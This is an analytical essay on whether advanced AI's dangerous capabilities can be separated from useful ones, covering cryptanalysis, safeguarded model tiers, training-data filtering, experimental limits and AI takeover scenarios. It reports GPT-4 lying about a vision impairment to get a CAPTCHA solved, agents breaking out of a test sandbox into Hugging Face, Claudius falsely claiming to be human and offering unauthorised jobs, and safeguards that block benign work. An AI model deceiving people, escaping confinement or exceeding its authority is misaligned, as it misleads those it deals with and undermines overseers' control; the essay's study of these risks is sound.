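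On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and are not present in the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had already told the US government, and are withholding their methods. They plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, a change they had expected to take several years.

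Two companies found weaknesses separately, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. It is less clear whether the skill came as a by-product of general mathematics, because both companies deliberately test their models on cryptography and haven't explained how they trained these ones. Mythos Preview is a better example of a by-product.

In cryptography, the useful ability and the dangerous one are hard to tell apart. People trust a code after repeated attempts to break it have failed, so testing a code and attacking it are much the same work. After the July findings, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", meaning code-breaking (quoted in Willison, 2026). The world is replacing its old codes, and AI could expose the bad replacements before anyone depends on them. It would be a disaster if a criminal found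 the same flaws first. A developer who builds an AI that can test codes has also built one that can attack them, and can only try to control who uses it.

### One model, two products

Anthropic attempts that kind of control in how it sells its strongest models. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and describes them as "the same underlying model" (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

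The arrangement began in June with an earlier pair of products. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when a user asked Fable 5 about certain sensitive topics, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Mythos 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had evaluated on cyber tasks, and it scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on some of them. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its safeguards kept sending the questions to that model. For customers, two products built on the same model therefore had very different abilities.

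Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would similarly release its Astra model widely but at first limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

These releases show that a company can offer the public much of a model's usefulness while holding back some dangerous abilities, but not that it can build a model without those abilities, since Fable's underlying model has them all. The safeguards are imperfect, like all existing ones. In the terms of the bridge example, they change redirectability for most users, but not for Anthropic or the organisations it approves.

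Safeguards against harmful use also catch some harmless requests. Anthropic accepted this when it tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively, though they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. When Fable 5.1 proved better at cyber tasks, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin that still blocked some benign and borderline uses, though Anthropic reduced the number of outright mistakes. A wide margin wouldn't be necessary if harmless and harmful security work looked very different, so the blocked requests are some evidence for Nielsen's claim that the two lie close together.

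Still, Anthropic may prefer to keep the abilities because hospitals, software firms and governments will pay for them. It didn't build a model without them, but that is weak evidence that nobody could.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The most direct way to test whether dangerous abilities can be separated from useful ones is to train a model that never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models had the same design and differed mainly in what the researchers had removed from their training data.

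The filter started with a list of technical terms from scientific papers related to biological threats. It kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the collection, without further checks. The strictest version removed everything else. In a milder version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put back the ones that seemed harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

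The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge outside biology, common sense and reading comprehension. They did much worse on the hazardous biology questions, and no better than chance when they weren't given a list of answers to choose from. The researchers then trained the models further on the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after their initial training.

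Ren and colleagues found that models with more general ability knew more hazardous biology, but O'Brien and colleagues removed most of that hazardous knowledge while keeping general ability about the same. This suggests that, at least in small models, the two rise together largely because developers include material that teaches both in the training data.

This evidence has several limitations. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and were weak even for their size, so nobody knows whether the result holds for leading systems. The researchers tested factual knowledge related to biological threats, which is very different from the ability to carry out a project. They also erred on the side of removing too much. The strictest filter discarded 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the last, which may have harmed the models in ways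 that standard tests don't detect.

The most important limit is that the filtered models could still understand the subject they were ignorant of. When the researchers gave them a passage that contained the answer, they could use it about as well as anyone would expect. A model connected to a search engine could therefore look up much of what its developers had left out. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model may not add much in that case, because the person using it could have used the search engine too. That is reasonable for a single fact, but less reassuring when the hard part is finding, comparing and combining a hundred papers, which Nielsen describes as much of what an outstanding scientist does.

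O'Brien and colleagues also see an advantage in this limit. A company that keeps its model on its own computers could leave the sensitive knowledge out of the model and put it in a separate database. Everyone would use the same model, but it could consult the database only in sessions with trusted users, such as an approved biologist. A failure of the safeguards would expose less than it would under the Fable and Mythos arrangement.

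Filtering training data seems able to keep a model ignorant of a subject, but not to make it behave well. When other teams removed toxic and other harmful text, their models sometimes became easier to push into behaving badly. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, which a filter can catch, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a bad request.

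### Uneven ability and specialised services

A model's general ability doesn't completely determine its particular abilities, even without a filter. In Ren and colleagues' data, a single measure of general ability accounted for 70.8% of the differences in chat models' scores on the ordinary tests. The other 29.2% came from models being better at some things, and worse at others, than their general ability would suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this unevenness "jagged".

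However, a developer can't count on a system being weak at dangerous tasks. Mythos Preview was unexpectedly good at one of the more dangerous ones, and a superintelligence would by definition have few weaknesses.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed making AI systems' abilities uneven on purpose. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler argued that advanced AI could be a large collection of services rather than one general agent. Each service would be built for a limited job, such as translating, designing circuits or checking proofs, and some would develop new services when people wanted them. The collection could then do almost anything, although no part of it would be a mind with plans of its own.

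This proposal mainly addresses misalignment, and does so fairly well, since power over the world would not obviously help a translation service do its job. It does less about misuse. The drug-discovery software was the kind of limited service Drexler had in mind, and its owners turned it to a harmful aim without making it any more general. A collection that can build new services on request also needs safeguards to decide which requests to refuse. The proposal would help if the makers of a circuit-design service left biology out of it, because a thief who stole that service would get no help making a pathogen. But customers now pay for models that can do many different jobs, and companies have been building them.

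### Could a system rediscover what was left out?

The models in the filtering experiments couldn't do original research. A superintelligence could, and it might work out the missing material for itself, in which case filtering would only delay it from learning that material.

The length of the delay depends first on how much information is missing. Suppose a project needs 20 facts that the developers removed, and a system has the same independent chance r of working out each one. Its chance of getting them all is r²⁰, which is about 12% if r is 0.9 and about 82% if r is 0.99. The numbers are invented and real facts aren't independent, but the example shows how a filter could seem effective for one generation of models and then mostly fail for the next, after what looked like a small improvement in reasoning.

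Whether filtering works depends even more on what kind of fact is missing. In mathematics, a system can in principle recover everything by reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses they announced "have always existed" in the mathematics, and two sets of researchers reached their findings separately. Filtering would probably not have helped, because a filter can remove only what somebody has already written down. It is nearly as ineffective for software, because a good enough reader can find a program's flaws in the program itself.

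Facts about nature are harder to recover, as one of Nielsen's own examples shows. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb called Castle Bravo. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons but got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. They were outstanding physicists with a good theory, but they lacked a fact about how a material behaves in unusual conditions. More intelligence might have led them to doubt the assumption, but they would most likely have had to measure the reaction to be sure.

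Nielsen would answer that the measurements often exist already. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, surpassed the best human scientists by learning from public data. A filter that removes papers about dangerous viruses leaves papers about harmless viruses, immune systems and chemistry, and a good enough scientist might use those to work out much of what was removed. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, was trained on the genomes of about 128,000 organisms, but its makers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life. The model does very badly on viruses that infect people. Nielsen doubts that this gap will last, partly because people who develop gene therapies have good reasons to want it filled.

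Developers could also remove the neighbouring subjects. But the better a system reasons, the more they would have to remove, and in biology, removing enough would take out most of what makes the system useful to medicine. For a superintelligent biologist, gaps in knowledge probably can't keep dangerous abilities separate from useful ones for long unless something also stops the system from looking up the missing facts or running experiments that would reveal them.

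## What can intelligence not do without bodies, tools and laboratories?

Eight days after Coxon resigned, Business Insider quoted several researchers who thought the most extreme scenarios were exaggerated, especially the one in which AI designs a deadly virus. One was Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and president of an AI university in the United Arab Emirates. According to a Chinese account of the article, 凤凰网's *多名研究人员称“AI末日论”存在夸大成分* (2026), Xing said that producing the blueprint of a virus is completely different from producing the virus. The differences are materials, manufacturing and whether the design works biologically. He thought anyone who equates the two is either ignorant or lying for attention.

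Anselm Levskaya, a senior research engineer at Google who has built DNA synthesisers and worked on engineering viruses, added that once the virus was made, somebody would still have to test whether it behaved as intended, and that its behaviour would depend on complicated biology that nobody can simply design at a computer.

So a blueprint can fail because nobody builds it, or because it doesn't work once built. A superintelligence might avoid some failures of the second kind by reasoning more carefully, but that may not be enough if the design depends on a fact nobody has measured.

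The month before, Axios' *Now AI can create new viruses* (2026) reported that a Stanford-led team had used AI to design viruses that infect and kill the bacterium E. coli, and had published the work in Science. Both Xing and his opponents could cite the study. It shows that AI can produce working designs, at least for viruses that attack bacteria. But the viruses couldn't infect anything until people made them in a laboratory, and nobody could be sure before then that the designs worked.

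The objection that a superintelligence would have no body, tools or laboratory covers three separate problems. The system might lack the means to act, a quick way to learn, or any power over other people. An outstanding cook locked in a library with every cookbook ever printed would have all three problems. She has no stove, so she can't make dinner. She can't taste anything, so any new recipe she invents is a guess. And nobody outside has agreed to lend her money, work in her kitchen or eat at her restaurant. These problems need different answers, because a stove would let her cook and help her test recipes but wouldn't bring her any customers.

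### No means of acting

The lack of a body, tools and laboratories is the simplest of the three limits, and in one sense nobody disputes it. Genewein and colleagues list physical manipulation among the fundamental limits on any superintelligence. Some arrangements of matter cannot be made with a given amount of space and energy, and making the others takes time and resources.

The disagreement is about how long a system would lack the physical means to act. It might get them through people it hires or persuades, commercial services, or automated laboratories. Axios lists "gaining access to real-world systems", long-term planning and evading oversight as things AI would still have to get better at before people could lose control of it.

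Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, thinks the debate about existential risk has drifted too far into science fiction. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the platform Hugging Face during a test. 凤凰网 reports that Gomez sees this as only an agent carrying out a cybersecurity task in a sandbox, or closed testing environment, that wasn't secure enough. That is a fair reply to anyone who sees malice in the incident, but it is less reassuring about what agents can gain access to, because the developers had meant the sandbox to keep them in.

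### Luuk's three routes to impact

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to put the objection into numbers. Hendrik Luuk, who works at Pfizer and the University of Tartu in Estonia, writes an agent's impact as

impact = I × K × C + K × C + C.

I is the agent's intelligence, K is its usable knowledge of the task, and C is its control, which we have been calling access. Each is scored between 0 and 1. The first term covers discovery, when an agent uses intelligence to find something new. The second covers know-how, such as following a good recipe, which takes little intelligence. The last covers control alone. Luuk's example is a leader of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state and does enormous harm with it, despite understanding little about economics or engineering.

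Intelligence is only ever multiplied by the other two factors, so it contributes nothing if either is zero. Luuk illustrates the need for knowledge with Archimedes, who was probably as brilliant as Einstein but couldn't have discovered relativity without the mathematics and experiments of later centuries. Luuk concludes that a superintelligence would likewise start from what its contemporaries know.

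We can rewrite the formula as C × (IK + K + 1), which shows how much the answer depends on its form. Doubling an agent's control always doubles its impact, but raising its intelligence from nothing to the maximum adds at most 50%, because even with perfect knowledge the part in brackets only rises from 2 to 3. This difference comes from adding the three terms with equal weight, not from evidence about the world. Luuk calls the sum an accounting device rather than a calibrated law, and it is best read that way. It is a useful reminder that intelligence needs something to work with, but we can't use it to judge how much control matters compared with intelligence.

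The formula also describes a single moment. It takes the agent's knowledge and control as given, whereas Coxon worries that an intelligent system would use its intelligence to get more of both. Luuk responds by listing the conditions for a superintelligence to cause a catastrophe fast, which he defines as within minutes to a couple of weeks. Once the system exists, it must either know enough already or learn it quickly, and it must quickly turn that knowledge into control. The knowledge and control together must be enough for a catastrophe, and somebody, or the system itself, must misuse them straight away.

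Luuk thinks different scenarios fail at different points. If the means of catastrophe already exist behind a weak barrier, the system may not need to learn much. If everything it needs is digital, it may be able to learn very fast. But if it has to invent a new physical technology, it has to run experiments, which Luuk argues would take months or years.

### How much faster does a better guesser learn?

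To estimate how much intelligence speeds up learning, Luuk imagines an agent choosing which hypothesis to test next. Some hypotheses are productive, meaning that confirming them leads to progress, and the rest are a waste of time. The agent has a skill b between 0 and 1. With probability b it picks the best productive hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If r is the share of hypotheses that are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is

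b + (1 − b)r.

The average number of tests until the next success is 1 divided by that chance. For two agents with skills b1 and b2, the speed-up from the better agent's intelligence is therefore

M = (b1 + (1 − b1)r) / (b2 + (1 − b2)r).

Suppose b1 is 0.9, b2 is 0.1, and one hypothesis in ten is productive. The better agent succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.91, and the other with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.19. M is 0.91/0.19, about 4.8. The better agent needs 1.1 tests per success on average, and the other needs 5.3.

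| Share of productive hypotheses (r) | Chance of success, b = 0.9 | Chance of success, b = 0.1 | Speed-up (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.901 | 0.109 | 8.3 |
| close to 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |

Intelligence gives no advantage when every hypothesis is productive, because it doesn't matter which one the agent picks. When almost none are productive, random guesses rarely succeed, so success depends on skill. The speed-up then approaches its upper limit of b1/b2, which is 9 here.

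Luuk then ran simulations of a longer search. Each simulation had 100 hypotheses about an imaginary world. Whether confirming one of them helped depended on which others the agent had already confirmed, and the agent could not test some until it had established the facts they relied on. In most settings, Luuk also added extra hypotheses that could never help. The agent tested one hypothesis at a time until no improvements were left. A test took 1 unit of time in the digital settings and 100 in the physical ones. In two settings, ten important hypotheses also required approval, which made testing them 20 times slower in the digital case and 5 times slower in the physical one.

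Luuk ran 3,000 simulations in all, with six settings, five levels of skill and 100 runs of each combination. The average times for three of the levels were:

| Setting | Ordinary agent (b = 0.1) | Superintelligent agent (b = 0.9) | Perfect chooser (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in hand, no duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 |
| Most knowledge in hand, some duds | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 |
| Digital, little knowledge | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
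| Digital, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| Physical, little knowledge | 8,753 | 979 | 902 |
| Physical, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 |

Even the perfect chooser, which never wasted a test if a productive one was available, needed 902 units in the physical setting, against 9.4 in the digital one. Almost all of this gap comes from Luuk's decision to make each physical test take 100 times as long. The perfect chooser needed about nine tests in either case. (The physical hypotheses also interacted in more complicated ways, so the two settings aren't an exact comparison.)

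The first two rows show what Luuk calls a dilemma for anyone who expects a superintelligence to advance very quickly. When the remaining work is easy, intelligence speeds it up by a factor of only 1.8. Adding duds raises the factor to 7.5, but only because the ordinary agent becomes much slower, while the superintelligent agent is no faster than before. Large speed-ups therefore occur on hard problems, and a hard problem that also needs slow physical tests can still take a long time even with a large speed-up.

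The length of the wait depends on how long a test takes. If 100 units is a week, the ordinary agent takes about 20 months in the physical setting and the superintelligent agent takes just under ten weeks. If 100 units is a year, the ordinary agent takes about 88 years and the superintelligent agent takes about ten years. In both cases the experiments limit the superintelligence, as Luuk says, but a rival that does 20 months of research in ten weeks would still be alarming.

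The effect of the approvals can also be read in two ways. Luuk emphasises that they slow the superintelligent agent more, which is true in proportion. In the digital setting, it takes 4.9 times as long with approvals as without, while the ordinary agent takes only 1.6 times as long. But the ordinary agent loses more time in total, about 56 units compared with 41. Approvals reduce the superintelligent agent's relative lead, but it still finishes almost three times as fast.

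### What the model takes for granted

Luuk acknowledges that the simulations illustrate his assumptions and don't measure any real AI system. He calls the assumption that a test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is the model's "strongest structural commitment". A clever agent might find a quicker test, a cheaper substitute, or a theory that makes some tests unnecessary. Luuk answers that somebody has to check each new method too, which takes time. But he concedes that later tests could then be much faster, and that the simulation leaves this out.

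Suppose a project needs nine tests that take 100 units of time each, or 900 in total. An agent spends the first 100 units developing and checking a new method that cuts each test to 10 units, so the whole project takes 190. The method saves 710 units, while the perfect chooser could save none by picking better hypotheses because its picks were already perfect.

The agent also tests one hypothesis at a time. With nine laboratories it might run all nine tests at once and finish in 100 units, unless some tests depend on the results of others. Luuk replies that they often do, that a year-long test still takes a year, and that running many laboratories requires more control. These are good points, but the limit then becomes the longest chain of tests that have to follow one another, which may be much shorter than the full list.

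The ceiling on the speed-up depends on the skill Luuk assumed for the ordinary agent. Skill here is a probability, which can't exceed 1, and Luuk set the ordinary agent's at 0.1, so no agent can be more than ten times as fast. When Luuk lowered the ordinary agent's skill to 0.009, the ceiling for the superintelligent agent rose to 100, and the simulated speed-up in the physical setting was 55. At 0.0009, the ceiling was 1,000 and the speed-up was 82. Which comparison to make depends on how good real scientists are at picking hypotheses, and we can't learn that from the model.

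A real scientist's skill also probably falls as problems get harder, but in the model, the ordinary agent picks the best hypothesis one time in ten whether there are ten bad ones or ten million. Luuk cites an estimate of about 10³³ drug-like molecules, and no chemist picks a working medicine from that many one time in ten. If human skill falls much faster than a superintelligence's, neither the ratio b1/b2 nor the ceiling has a fixed value.

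Luuk's definition of skill also leaves out part of what makes a good experimenter. It rewards guesses that turn out to be right, and the simulated agents learn nothing useful from a wrong one. Suppose one bulb in a string of 1,024 Christmas lights is dead, and an electrician has a meter that can check any stretch of the string. She checks half of it, then half of the faulty part, and so on, and finds the bulb in ten tests. Checking the bulbs one by one would take about 500 tests on average. Her guess about which half contains the fault is wrong half the time, but a wrong guess is as useful as a right one. Luuk replies that better-designed experiments would save only a constant factor, and that the perfect chooser already needs close to the fewest tests possible. That supports the claim about the minimum number of tests, but it doesn't show how far above the minimum an ordinary scientist is,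 and most of the speed-up would come from closing that gap.

Some of the assumptions favour the machine. The perfect chooser is assumed to know in advance which untested hypotheses will succeed, so it would hardly need experiments. A real system with gaps in its knowledge would do worse.

Luuk's conclusion is about speed, and he accepts that catastrophes could also happen slowly. Suppose a government directs a superintelligence to develop a new weapon over three years. Slow experiments wouldn't prevent that, although they would give other people time to notice and respond. If the harmful task has been done before, the system may not need new discoveries. Luuk accepts that control would then be the only remaining barrier.

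### Science after reasoning becomes cheap

In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), Nathan DeBardeleben, a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reaches a similar conclusion without a formula. DeBardeleben assumes that AI is better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that can be done through a computer, and asks what would then hold science back. Accelerators would still have limited beam time and telescopes limited observing schedules. Somebody would have to prepare the specimens, and a safety review might have to come before the instrument could run. Scientists would also have no second chance to observe some events if they missed them.

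DeBardeleben accepts that very capable systems would also get better at deciding what to test and interpreting the results. But he argues that some tasks need something reasoning can't provide, and that "an unmade measurement is unavailable to a model".

Mathematics shows how fast research can go when it needs no physical experiments. Mathematicians keep a public table of the largest known networks in which each point has a limited number of links and any two points are within a limited number of steps of each other. DeBardeleben counts 192 new records between January and early October 2026, affecting 80 of the table's 126 entries. Also in October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. A computer can both propose and check such results,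 so it can start the next attempt immediately.

A system may run out of new ideas even when ideas are easy to produce. DeBardeleben describes an experiment by Pal and colleagues in which an AI system built up a web of concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. It kept adding concepts, but after a few hundred rounds they took it no further from where it had started. DeBardeleben suggests that at some point an experiment is more useful than another round of thought. Pal and colleagues' result alone doesn't show that a superintelligence would get stuck in the same way, since a better reasoner might get much further before it did.

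*Scaling Science* (2026) also predicts that the main bottleneck in discovery will move to evaluation and physical feedback as ideas become easier to generate. It adds that scientists tend to publish the experiments that worked, so a system that learns from papers sees much less of what went wrong and has less evidence for judging the conditions under which an experiment will fail. Many of the missing results are in laboratory notebooks and company files. A system that could read those would need to run fewer experiments, so its access affects what it can learn as well as what it can do.

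Bostrom has argued that a superintelligence might work out a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk answers with the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 but detected only in 2012. The example supports Luuk, but it also suggests that good theorists can be right decades before a test confirms it. Someone who wants to do harm doesn't need as much proof as physicists do, and may act on a theory that is only probably right. They risk being wrong, as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb were about lithium.

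Simulations can replace some experiments. DeBardeleben agrees that a good simulation can rule out many candidates before any laboratory work begins, but it is only as reliable as the measurements behind it. Genewein and colleagues add that if nobody can simulate an organism, an economy or a society precisely enough, an experiment on it has to run at the speed of the real world. A slow experiment can take up much of a human scientist's career, but they note that waiting is less of a burden for an AI system, which can pause for as long as necessary and resume where it stopped while its copies work on other things.

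### Scarce information and chaos

Some questions have no reliable answer, however long a system waits. Francis Heylighen, who wrote *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that more reasoning helps enormously with chess, coding and theorems but brings diminishing returns with people, markets or the weather. There is "no unlimited supply of reliable information" from which to make predictions. Crime statistics may show roughly where and when crimes are likely, but no system can predict who will commit which crime at which moment, because nobody has data on what everyone is feeling and doing.

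Heylighen adds that AI's recent progress came from absorbing what people had written down, which took them millennia of observation and testing to learn. A system that reflects on that material may correct mistakes and understand it more deeply, but it can't get new facts about the outside world that way. Someone has to decide what is worth measuring and go out with instruments to measure it. Heylighen thinks people working with AI, robots and sensors will do this best, and that no AI system could do it alone.

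Chaos makes the shortage worse, because small errors in what a forecaster knows grow until the forecast is useless. If an error of size e doubles every d days, and the forecast fails once the error reaches E, the forecast lasts

T = d × log₂(E/e) days.

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast fails once the error has grown a thousandfold. The forecast then lasts about ten days, since ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would add only ten more days, and so would another thousandfold improvement. These figures are invented, but any system whose errors grow this way has the same problem. Better reasoning can bring a forecast closer to this limit, but extending the limit requires better measurements.

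Heylighen's argument and the mathematics of chaos are convincing about the limits of long-range prediction, but causing harm may not require it. An insurance company makes money without knowing which of its customers will crash their cars. A cyclist can't calculate where she will be in a minute, but she stays upright by correcting small errors as they arise. A system that can observe and act as it goes often needs less foresight than one that has to make a single perfect plan. This makes access more important again, because a system without it can't make those corrections.

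A related limit is that some tasks leave little room to do better than people already do, which Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, calls a lack of headroom. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful child, and forks are already about as good as they can be. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, and she expects the most in contests, where being slightly better than an opponent can decide the result, and in tasks where thinking takes up most of the time. War is a contest, so even if there is a limit on how well anyone can predict a war, the better predictor could still win.

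Genewein and colleagues also list more remote limits, such as the speed of light, the minimum energy for computing, and problems that no algorithm can solve. None of these limits protects anyone from a pathogen or a missile. Many of the limits on computing apply only to the worst cases, and approximate answers are often good enough. Genewein and colleagues say that their list does not easily settle whether a superintelligence could do any particular thing, such as curing ageing. The same must be true of harmful tasks, so for each one we would have to find out which facts are missing and how long it would take to measure them.

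### Intelligence and power

A system could have hands and a laboratory and still have no influence over people. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that, by the same definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

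This is almost Legg and Hutter's definition, but their formula doesn't lead to the conclusion about Stalin, because very few of the environments it covers would give him a secret police. Patel's criticism applies to people who use the definition loosely and assume that "very intelligent" means "able to get what it wants in our world".

Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled us, because their designers deliberately made strategic reasoning decisive. In real life, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Trump is powerful because the American government, which hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate, gives him a lot of authority. Physicists do not run the world, despite their intelligence. Patel also points out that AI systems are becoming smarter through training on particular valuable tasks, such as coding, that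 have little to do with gaining power.

Grace has collected evidence for a similar view. Elephants are much cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, but this doesn't give them power over everyone else. Elected politicians are only somewhat more intelligent than their voters, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

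One reply is that people are all so similar in intelligence that comparing them tells us little about a superintelligence. Grace answers with chess ratings, which show that people can differ hugely in a mental skill. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent. Grace puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points, and the gap between an amateur and someone making random moves at perhaps 400 to 2,800.

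In chess, a gap of 2,000 rating points practically decides the game. A large gap in general intelligence seems to decide far less in life, partly because people, unlike chess players, don't start with equal resources. Grace asks why we should expect a clever person with few resources to overtake a less clever one who already has money, allies and a good reputation. If I take the chess comparison further than she does, it supports her point, since a grandmaster who starts without a queen or rooks may still beat a beginner but would probably lose to a good club player.

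 If she is right, how far intelligence can take a system depends a great deal on what people let it start with.

The evidence from individuals applies less well to large numbers of AI systems. Patel describes Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. But Britain had many people like him, and their work helped it build a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and doubts that a single AI will outthink the world.

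A reply to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that this shouldn't reassure anyone. Developers can run thousands of nearly identical copies of a model, and each could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. The copies wouldn't need a leader like Trump to hold them together. They would still lack legitimacy, since nobody has to obey a thousand copies any more than one, but Britain's empire did not depend on the consent of the people it conquered. Patel's account of authority describes power within a society better than power between societies, where better technology has often been enough to win.

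Grace also limits her claim, because she thinks the outcome depends on how much thinking AI does in total. All the AI systems together probably couldn't take over the world if they were slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they were as capable as a million modern civilisations.

In one future Grace imagines, AI systems own no property, can't vote and don't get paid, and most people are suspicious of them. They are also extremely persuasive, and nobody can stop them from talking. They lack power mainly because people know what the systems want and refuse to give it to them.

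## How could a system without a body still act in the world?

The usual reply to the objection that a system has no body is that others can act for it. Those others might be a user who takes its advice, people it hires or persuades, firms that sell it services, or machines it controls. Some harm needs no physical action because it happens entirely inside computers. The evidence is much better for some of these routes than for others.

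### A user who follows instructions

A system without a body can affect the physical world by advising people, as when someone fixes a boiler by following a chatbot's instructions. It is less clear how much a system can achieve through a helper who knows far less than it does.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, imagine an extreme case in which a language model runs on a server, browses the internet, writes its own tools and has one cooperative human. The human sets a goal and does exactly what the model asks, so every idea for reaching it has to come from the model. If the goal is to make a certain amount of money by a deadline, the model might sell code fixes and data processing, compare what each kind of work earns, and ask the human to transfer money or get past an identity check. Ma and Narayanan argue that a well-built agent of this kind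 could complete arbitrarily complex tasks "on par with the capability of the cooperative human".

An important limit on a system that acts through people is their physical skill. A surgeon on the phone can tell a passer-by to press on a wound, and may save a life, but can't talk the passer-by through a heart bypass. A camera and months of practice would help, but the work would still depend on the passer-by's hands. Ma and Narayanan chose an online task, which requires little manual skill, and assumed that computing costs nothing. In biology, researchers have tried to measure the limit by giving novices an AI system and watching them work in a laboratory.

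If the people helping a system are already skilled, it may only have to supply the part they lack. Lee (2026) reports in *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* that Anthropic found developers based in Russia had used Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones that could coordinate with one another. The developers had their own drones and had loaded the software onto real hardware for simulations. Anthropic banned their accounts. Lee doesn't report that anyone flew the swarm in combat, so the case shows only that AI-written software was loaded onto the hardware.

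### People a system hires or persuades

A system acting alone would have to find its own helpers. The best-known test of whether a model could do this appears in OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, was testing whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself. GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see, and the worker solved the puzzle.

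The researchers gave GPT-4 a lot of help. They suggested using TaskRabbit and, because the model couldn't browse the web, carried out its actions on the site. OpenAI reported that the model was ineffective at the larger task of copying itself and gathering resources. The model did come up with the lie that persuaded the worker. But the worker had little reason to ask more, since solving a picture puzzle for a stranger seems harmless, and would presumably have questioned a dangerous request more closely.

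A later model made a clumsier attempt to hire someone. In an Anthropic experiment, an AI shopkeeper was told that people were stealing from its fridge. It offered the employee who had reported the thefts $10 an hour to become its security officer. It backed down after another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage.

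Persuasion in that experiment mostly worked in the other direction, and the models were much easier to persuade than the people around them. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the shop's new AI manager, and the shopkeeper accepted this. It then confused naming the manager with choosing one and announced that a human employee named Mihir was now chief executive. The experimenters had to step in. A system that can talk almost anyone into almost anything, like those in the future Grace imagines, is still conjecture.

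### Running a shop

Running a shop is a good test of whether a system can get things done by buying goods and services. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) began with an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, managing a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, nicknamed Claudius, was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money, once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees goad it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

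In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran the shop with better tools. Claudius could now look up what it had paid for its stock, and Anthropic told it to check prices and delivery times before promising anything. The business improved a great deal, mostly stopped having weeks at a loss, and expanded to New York and London. The AI manager was less successful, approving Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. At one point, the two agents were ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such deals.

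People still did much of the work. They delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and rescued the agents from awkward situations with customers. Claudius could collect money from customers, but Anthropic gave it no way to make payments, so that it would have to check with a human before every purchase.

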